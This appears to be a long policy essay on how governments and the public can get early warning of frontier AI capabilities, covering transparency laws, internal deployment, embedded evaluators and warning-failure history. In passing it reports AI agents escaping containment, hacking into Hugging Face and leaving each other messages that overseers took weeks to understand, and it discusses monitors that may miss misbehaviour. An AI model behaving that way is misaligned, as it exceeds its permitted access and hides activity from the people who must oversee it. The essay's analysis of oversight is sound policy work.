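The fullest study of the law so far, *Trust but Verify* (2026), is more favourable. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. Its title comes from the approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended to Newsom after the veto. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. The study argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies check them.

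Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step and say that California still needs stronger evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They think early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports will shape the system for years. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another writer is at Anthropic, and one adviser is at OpenAI.

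The study's case for evidence is sound, but SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The legislature removed the audits, and the act gives the office that receives the summaries no power to test a model. Illinois will come closer to the study's ideal in 2028, when auditors with no financial interest in a developer can see its unredacted documents. But those auditors will check whether the developer followed its framework, not whether a model has abilities that the framework overlooked.

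### The EU's powers and its research exemption

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The power to evaluate matters most for early warning, because it means the Commission doesn't have to wait for an incident or rely on the company's own tests.

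The powers are weaker for models that aren't on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers believed the exemption put such testing outside the Commission's powers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

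The exemption fits OpenAI's research model best, since the company never intended to release it. Testing in real-world conditions falls outside the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents' escape into the real world doesn't fit that definition well.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for OpenAI because the model went on general sale on 9 July, and OpenAI's timeline dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to 10 July and the days after. OpenAI can't easily describe its agents' part in the intrusion as testing before release. It could argue that an internal experiment is still research even when customers already use the same model, but the exemption, as written, depends on when the model reached the market.

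If the Commission wins on GPT-5.6 Sol but loses on the research model, companies will have to send it incident reports about the models they sell but not about the stronger models they are still testing. The research model was responsible for most of the break-in, and OpenAI described it as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

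## How can outsiders learn about models used only inside a company?

OpenAI never planned to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a government that tests models shortly before release would never have tested it.

Companies often have stronger models than any they sell, usually for ordinary reasons. A company's own researchers can use a new model as soon as it is trained, but a public release also requires safety tests, filters against misuse and enough computing capacity to serve millions of customers. Some models are experiments, and others cost too much to run for the public. Keeping a model private also prevents rivals from training their own models on its answers.

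Caution can also widen the gap between the models a company uses and the ones it releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Its staff, however, will wait only 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. The pause may well protect the public from misuse, but anyone who judges Anthropic by its products will have a more outdated picture of what its models can do.

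The faster a company's models improve, the more outsiders miss. If staff use a model for three months before customers do, the public sees the frontier as it was three months ago. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month delay hides as much progress as a six-month delay did before.

A model can also help to build its successor during those months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers the company's internal use more likely than customers' use to lead to a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend.

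### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

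That day's results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as exactly solving some famously intractable problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

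Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer do the checking. A company can therefore reveal a hidden ability more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because it can publish the proofs and keep its training methods secret.

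The public had some notice before the manuscripts. In May, 128 to 158 days earlier, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

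An attentive outsider could therefore have known by June that OpenAI had an unreleased model able to settle a well-known problem. But a single success could come from a model that solves one open problem in ten, or from one that succeeded by luck after thousands of attempts. FrontierMath scores couldn't show which was true, because the benchmark had become too easy.

The most useful figure would have been the model's success rate on a fixed list of open problems. OpenAI must have roughly known this rate while it was preparing the manuscripts, and could have published it earlier without releasing the model or explaining how it worked. Mathematicians choosing a research topic and people whose security depends on hard mathematics would have welcomed the notice.

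### A private warning about cryptography

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December, 60 days after OpenAI posted the manuscripts, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and describes no methods. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

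They had told the US government first. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

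Keeping the method secret is easier to defend in this case than in almost any other, because publishing it would have helped attackers immediately, while a large organisation needs months or years to replace its cryptography. The warning also reached people who could act on it, and British officials could vouch for it, so the public didn't have to take the companies' word.

Everyone else had to guess what was affected. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. A bank that relied on a different standard had no official list of what was affected.

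The companies gave this warning voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of incident, and a mathematical discovery isn't one of them. If either company had kept quiet, the government might have learned of the weakness from the other company or from an attacker.

Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a third may soon do the same. UK AISI recently found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. If followers took that long after the announcement to repeat this discovery, they would do so between April and July 2027, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch. This estimate is rough, because hacking tests on released models may be a poor guide to cryptography research by unreleased ones. But an organisation that waits for the algorithms to be named before it starts switching could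 easily be late.

### What companies report about themselves

Apollo Research made the general case for rules on internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), when such rules hardly existed. It expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. It warned that a misaligned model used for AI research could corrupt the development of later models until the company lost control of them, or that a small group could use a model nobody else knew about to gain enormous power. Apollo recommended that companies set rules for who may use a new model and for what, create internal bodies to oversee this, share key facts with selected outsiders, and plan with governments for emergencies.

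State lawmakers have adopted only a little of this, namely confidential quarterly summaries and protection for some whistleblowers. The summaries would be more useful if they also gave the date a model becomes available to most employees. The AI commentator Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this date puts a model the company never released on the same timeline as the models it sold. A company could file the date with a few test scores and reveal very little to its rivals about how it trained the model.

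In September 2026, Anthropic published more than any of these laws required. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the following values for the first two.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
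|---|---|---|
| AI-led research | Share of AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises | 26% in August 2026; under 1% in February |
| AI collaboration or more | Share in which Claude at least collaborates with people | Over 90% in August |
| Full autonomy | Share in which Claude needs no human involvement | None in August |
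| Blocking | Share of agents' actions that a monitor stops before they happen | About 0.002% of more than 1 billion decisions in August |
| Later review | Conversations that a second system flags after the event | About 100,000 a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers |

To calculate AI's share of model-development work, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI performed each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

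Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, and any bias the two models shared would be hard to spot. The result also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. A model that leads 26 percent of the work may not produce 26 percent of the progress, since a few decisions about what to try next may matter more than hundreds of routine jobs.

The rise since February is striking, but two measurements are too few for a forecast. A straight line through them has Claude leading half of the work by about February 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is more usual when a new technology spreads, gives October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027. Publishing the figure every month would soon show which estimate is closest.

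The oversight figures are harder to interpret. The monitor blocks about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 a month. Such a low rate might mean the agents behave well, or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. People review only about one in 2,000 of the flagged conversations, so the review depends almost entirely on how well software ranks the rest. An outsider would learn more from a test in which somebody plants bad behaviour and counts how often the monitors catch it.

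Anthropic based its figures for how it divides compute between AI development and safety research on the week of 13 to 20 July. It warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the share of compute is a poor guide to the overall effort. Researchers outside the companies have suggested other measures, such as how scientists spend their time and how often AI systems try to subvert controls.

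Even a single published number can be informative. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. A simple economic model shows how eight times as much code could double output. In this model, research output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1 − s), where s is the importance of coding. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 when s is one third and 2.8 when s is one half.

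Kwa's result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with him. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the same model gives 1.6 and 2. An outsider could therefore tell that something important had changed inside Anthropic, but would need better data to estimate how much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

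Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

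Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, including the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

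The estimate also depends on which models are included, and falls to 1.4 with every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

Mowshowitz notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in speed, could explain the data from public models alone. Including unreleased internal models makes this explanation much less likely and raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

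METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The overall effect could be much smaller. If setting up an experiment takes half of a research cycle and waiting for the training run takes the other half, making the set-up 12 times as fast lets a researcher complete only about 1.8 times as many cycles. METR was right to give the polls little weight, because people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

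METR's finding was only partly a surprise. Amodei had written in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. Anthropic had also estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR published. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate was useful to people who distrusted Anthropic's figures because it came from outside the company.

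### The evidence that stayed private

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

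Outsiders can therefore examine only the benchmark estimates above, but METR also based its conclusion on unpublished evidence. A reader who finds a range of 1.1 to 2.9 unconvincing can't tell whether that evidence would settle the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might have started a debate without settling the question, though more people could have taken part.

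The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

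METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this possibility 113 days after 15 July. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

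### What evaluators may see and publish

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. He wanted them to have continuing access much like an employee's, so that they could check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The next month, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that they can use the company's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and have company hardware and a place to work.

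OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which develops ways to examine AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic, including two METR projects that predate or fall outside the new access.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do about publication |
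|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November assessment at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could refuse a request | Redact any non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team can | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
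| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team | Limit publication more than it can for METR |
| The four organisations at OpenAI | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest of these. An evaluator limited to an agreed scope may miss problems that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's agents left each other messages for weeks before anyone understood what they meant, and someone free to browse the records would have had the best chance of noticing. However, OpenAI has given access to four organisations with different skills, while Anthropic reserves its fullest access for one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and describes early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

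Delay matters as much as redaction for early warning. A complete report that arrives three months late is useful to historians and to companies developing later models, but may come too late for anyone deciding what to do about the model it describes.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an evaluator can disagree in public even under weak terms. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the company's models up to Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

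The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the risk that a misaligned model might do serious harm. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that this risk was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they believed Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

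Anthropic could have vetoed this review or cut any part of it, and to its credit did neither. But the review was reassuring mainly because the models had limited ability, so that reassurance will not last as the models improve.

### Who should decide what stays secret?

Anthropic argues for keeping some details confidential because they would help malicious actors, and others, such as compute and training information, because they are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see these details and publish their conclusions. After METR's assessment, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is also a reason for concern for people who worry about the speed of AI development, because a full account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help its rivals do the same.

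This arrangement lets the company decide what counts as sensitive, which is its weakness. In October, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it couldn't share. Seven weeks later, Jared Kaplan disclosed some of both. Anthropic evidently had good reasons to publish by then, since it was arguing about how to limit AI development. But if the company can publish such facts within weeks of withholding them, at least some of the secrecy is a choice.

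Before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's safety work, scientists with no stake in the industry could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators are. The last benefit is the hardest to get any other way, because readers who see only a verdict may not be able to tell a careful investigation from a lenient one.

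In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Karpf points out that bank supervisors have power because the government sends them, while Anthropic invites its evaluators. Karpf also expects money to undermine their independence, because people who sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron.

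The comparison with Enron's auditor is unfair to METR in one respect, because Enron paid for its audits. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. Its published criticisms don't read like those of a captured auditor either. But Karpf is right that METR depends on Anthropic's consent, and an evaluator that expects to ask for access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

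A legal right of access would remove that dependence. Amodei asked for one in September, when he called on governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation. As a quicker step, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR assessment and whatever else Anthropic knows. Members of Congress could then read the redacted evidence without revealing it to rivals.

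Companies have good reason to keep training methods confidential, along with unrepaired weaknesses such as those in cryptography. It is much harder to justify withholding when staff began using a model, its scores on standard tests, or the company's own estimate of how fast its research is moving. For example, learning in August that Anthropic thought its research might already be more than twice as fast would not have helped a rival build a better model.

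## Which mechanisms would have given warning in time?

DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model each showed an ability that many people had not prepared for. We can judge which mechanisms could have helped by asking, for each mechanism in each case, whether it could have reached the developer, when the first usable signal would have come, who would have received it, and what they could have done.

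Hindsight makes it too easy to identify mechanisms that would have given warning. Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the classic study of the attack on Pearl Harbor, defined a signal as evidence that points to an adversary's action, and noise as the irrelevant or inconsistent signs around it. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes her observation that people forget the noise first, which makes the signals look clearer than they were. A usable signal therefore had to point to a particular developer or ability, and be readable with the tools and staff of the time. High-Flyer's 10,000 chips do not meet this standard, because up to four other Chinese companies had as many.

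Each lead time in the table ends on the date at the top of its column. "Happened" marks events on the public record, and "possible" marks conjecture.

| Mechanism | DeepSeek R1: market fall, 27 January 2025 | Kimi K3: open weights, 27 July 2026 | Mythos Preview: announcement, April 2026 | OpenAI's mathematics model: manuscripts, 6 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking foreign models | Possible: 61 days | Happened: 4 days | Not foreign to Washington | Not foreign to Washington |
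| Testing before release | Out of reach | Out of reach before the hosted launch | Possible: about 30 days | None, as OpenAI planned no release |
| Transparency laws | No duties yet, and too little compute | Possible: 54 days or more | Possible: 1 to 30 days | None, as no law asks about mathematics |
| Incident reports | No known incident | No known incident until August | No known incident | Happened: 77 days, but about hacking |
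| Disclosure or outside access | Happened: 32 days, from a hint in a paper | Out of reach | Possible: from the day staff began using it | Happened: 128 to 158 days, from one proof |

A long lead time is worth little if the warning reaches someone who can't use it.

| Warning | Who would have received it | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test of DeepSeek's preview | The Commerce Department and the White House | Brief Congress and re-examine assumptions about chips |
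| Joint test of Kimi K3 | The public, including Moonshot | Prepare defences; only Moonshot could delay the weights |
| European notice about K3 | The EU's AI Office | Ask Moonshot questions, with no power yet to fine it |
| Test of Mythos Preview | CAISI and UK AISI | Help to organise repairs before the announcement |
| California's summary of internal risk from Mythos | A few people in the state's emergency office | Very little |
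| OpenAI's account of the July break-ins | Everyone | Ask what else the research model could do |
| OpenAI's proof in May | Everyone | Ask how often the model succeeded |

Disclosure is the only mechanism that gave a real warning in both a Chinese and an American case. In both, the developer decided what to reveal and when.

### Three dates for testing DeepSeek

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was a year old when DeepSeek released a preview of R1 online on 20 November 2024. It could have tested the preview then, V3 from 26 December, or R1 itself from 20 January 2025. How much warning each test would have given depends on how fast the institute could work. CAISI later needed seven days for Kimi K3 and about a month for most of its reports. The White House asked for its first evaluation of Chinese models in July 2025, and the evaluation came out 61 to 91 days later, depending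 on the day of the request. A team doing this for the first time in 2024 might have been just as slow.

| Model tested | Result after 7 days | Result after 30 days | Result after 61 to 91 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 preview | 61 days before the market fell | 38 days before | 7 days before to 23 days after |
| V3 | 25 days before | 2 days before | 29 to 59 days after |
| R1 | The same day | 23 days after | 54 to 84 days after |

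If each evaluation took a month, the institute would have finished its report on the preview before Christmas, on V3 the Saturday before the crash, and on R1 more than three weeks after the crash. At the pace of CAISI's first evaluation, even a report on the preview might have come too late.

Tests of the preview and of V3 would also have measured different things. The preview could have shown officials how well DeepSeek's model reasoned, but not how large it was or what it had cost to train. Testers would have had to send their questions to DeepSeek's servers, so they would probably have withheld their best private ones. DeepSeek released V3 with its weights and a detailed account of its training, but a tester who looked only at V3 would have badly underestimated R1, because reasoning training raised the base model's score on the AIME mathematics contest fivefold.

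The best plan would have been a quick test of the preview in November and another of V3 over the New Year. By 2 January, officials could have known that DeepSeek could make a strong reasoning model and had a good, cheap base model to build on.

A report in December would have gone to an outgoing administration. Many of the officials who read it would have left by 20 January, when President Trump took office and DeepSeek released R1. The institute's staff could have briefed the new officials, but nobody in Washington could have stopped the release. A government report probably wouldn't have stopped investors from selling Nvidia's shares either, since they already knew V3's price and R1's scores when they sold.

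### The other difficult entries

The European notice about Kimi K3 is the most speculative entry, because it would have been due only if K3's training passed 10^25 FLOP. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it activates the same fraction of them per token as V3, about 154 billion are active, and training on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With a third fewer active parameters, K3 would fall below the threshold.

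Suppose K3 did pass it, Moonshot knew from the start that it would, and training took 57 days, as V3's did. The notice would then have been due at least 43 days before training ended and at least 54 days before Moonshot released the weights. But the Commission couldn't enforce the rule until 2 August.

If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, Anthropic might have had an earlier clue, but could not have told from it how good K3 would be.

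The 30 days come from an executive order that Trump did not sign until June, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview in March. A similar review was still possible then, because Anthropic had already promised NIST access to its major models and CAISI had been publishing scores of models' hacking ability since 2025. CAISI may have done such a review, as the public doesn't know when CAISI first saw the model.

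An extra month of warning would have helped less than a faster response to the warning Anthropic gave. It came 120 to 149 days before Z.ai was due to release the weights of its comparable model, GLM-5.3. Only 24 of those days remained when the White House reviewed its testing framework with companies.

California's SB 53 could have produced a signal before the announcement. It took effect on 1 January, so a large developer's first quarterly summary of risks from internal use would normally have been due around the end of March. Anthropic would have had to mention Mythos Preview only if the model had used more than 10^26 FLOP and the company had already assessed the risk of using it internally. Even then, the few officials allowed to read the summary could have done little with it.

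OpenAI's mathematics model has the longest lead time in the table, but a single proof in May was a weak signal. There was more news by August. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) described how an OpenAI system's new results had impressed and frightened mathematicians, who could check the proofs themselves. Taylor, who established CAISI, published it 42 days before the 722 manuscripts appeared.

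The July break-ins gave outsiders a different kind of clue. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before the attack on Hugging Face. Careful readers of OpenAI's own account could tell that the company had a better system than it sold, but the hacking gave them no reason to expect a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

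### Would more information have changed the response?

Four days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington learned that Japanese diplomats were to destroy their codes. The day before the attack, the FBI watched staff at the consulate in Honolulu burn papers. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of Wohlstetter's explanation, this didn't help because conflicting information obscured the evidence and earlier false alarms had made officials less sensitive to warnings.

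The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, put more of the blame on expectations. American officials were alert in December 1941 but had prepared for a different Japanese move. In a passage that SKMurphy quotes, he wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that DeepSeek's R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, and that officials didn't talk to those researchers often enough. China watchers also failed to consider that engineers short of advanced chips might write software to suit the chips they had. An official who assumed that better AI always needs better hardware could have dismissed a good test score as a trick. Fist compares the episode to Huawei's 2023 smartphone, whose Chinese-made chip had already exposed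 a similar oversight.

The claim about researchers is probably too generous. The Cipher Brief reports that many leading American AI developers also said they were surprised. Some may have been reacting more to the price or the public's excitement than to R1's ability.

The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that better information would solve the problem. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, and that the major failures come mainly from leaders' psychology rather than from analysts missing the data. He notes that in 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when it came. The chief of staff had been wrong in May, so he had lost the credibility he needed to persuade his colleagues in October.

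People still disagree about where some famous warnings failed. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research showing that American agencies clearly warned of the Tet Offensive, the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that leaders pursuing other policies did not widely recognise the warnings. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that before Tet, analysts saw the build-up but didn't expect a major offensive during the holiday. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, question whether warning signs always exist. They used software to search declassified American diplomatic cables from the 1970s for unusual messages and sudden changes.

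*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) grades a warning separately on its analysis, its route to decision-makers, and their willingness to consider it. American agencies' warnings to the Biden administration before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 did well on all three. France and Germany remained unconvinced, partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* adds that the Western alliance strengthened its position only after the war started.

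By Ikani's standard, the four AI warnings failed at different points. SemiAnalysis had analysed DeepSeek well in May 2024, but no official seems to have had the job of passing such work on. UK AISI and CAISI analysed K3 quickly and made their findings public, but neither could make Moonshot act. The warning about Mythos Preview reached the White House, but officials took months to agree on a response. OpenAI's proof in May was public, but outsiders didn't have the figures to work out what it implied. A success rate would have helped them a great deal. More test results on Mythos Preview would probably have changed much less, because the danger was already clear.

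DeepSeek's R1 was a warning about Kimi K3. In July 2025, The Washington Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had been a wake-up call but that many in the American industry seemed not to have acted on it. K3 surprised the industry a year later, as O'Brien reported in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (2026). People were still watching for DeepSeek, and on the day K3 launched, Axios noted that an updated DeepSeek model was expected soon.

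The government had learned more than the industry and tested K3 far sooner than it had tested R1. UK AISI and CAISI noted in their joint report that four closed models had already completed the simulated network attack, so K3 made an existing ability cheaper and easier to get.

The markets were calmer too, although the two episodes are hard to compare. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the Nasdaq fell 1.4 percent on the Friday after the launch, but K3 had only added to an existing sell-off in technology shares. OODA Loop's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* called the launch the industry's second "DeepSeek moment" and suggested the alarm might be unwarranted.

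### Nine alarms, two of them real

More testing also means more false alarms. Suppose an office gives 40 new models a year a quick test, and two of them are true surprises. The test detects 90 percent of the surprises and wrongly raises the alarm for 20 percent of the ordinary models. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has the same difficulty. The office gets

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 real alarms and 38 × 0.2 = 7.6 false ones.

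That is about 9.4 alarms a year, of which about 1.8 are real, so any one alarm has a 19 percent chance of being real.

Overall accuracy is a misleading way to judge such a test. Betts repeats an old story about a British Foreign Office researcher who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming and was wrong only twice, which is 96 percent accuracy. An office that never raised an alarm about any of the 40 models would be right 95 percent of the time. The quick test is right only about 80 percent of the time, but it is far more useful because the office would miss every surprise.

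A slower test can separate the real alarms from the false ones, though it takes a team 30 days, compared with 7 for a quick test. Suppose the slower test also detects 90 percent of surprises but wrongly flags only 5 percent of ordinary models.

| Procedure | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Surprises missed a year | Team-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
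| Quick test of all 40 models | 1.8 | 7.6 | 19% | 0.2 | 280 |
| Slow test of all 40 models | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| Quick test of all 40, then slow test of the alarms | 1.6 | 0.4 | 81% | 0.4 | 562 |

Using the slow test only on the alarms makes each final alarm about four times as likely to be real, and takes less than half the work of giving every model the slow test. But a real surprise now has to be caught twice, so the chance of missing it rises from 10 to 19 percent.

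This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose half of the quick test's false alarms come from models trained on the benchmark questions, and the slow test uses the same questions. The slow test would then repeat all 3.8 of those false alarms, and only 29 percent of the final alarms would be real. The slow test therefore needs private tasks that the quick test didn't use.
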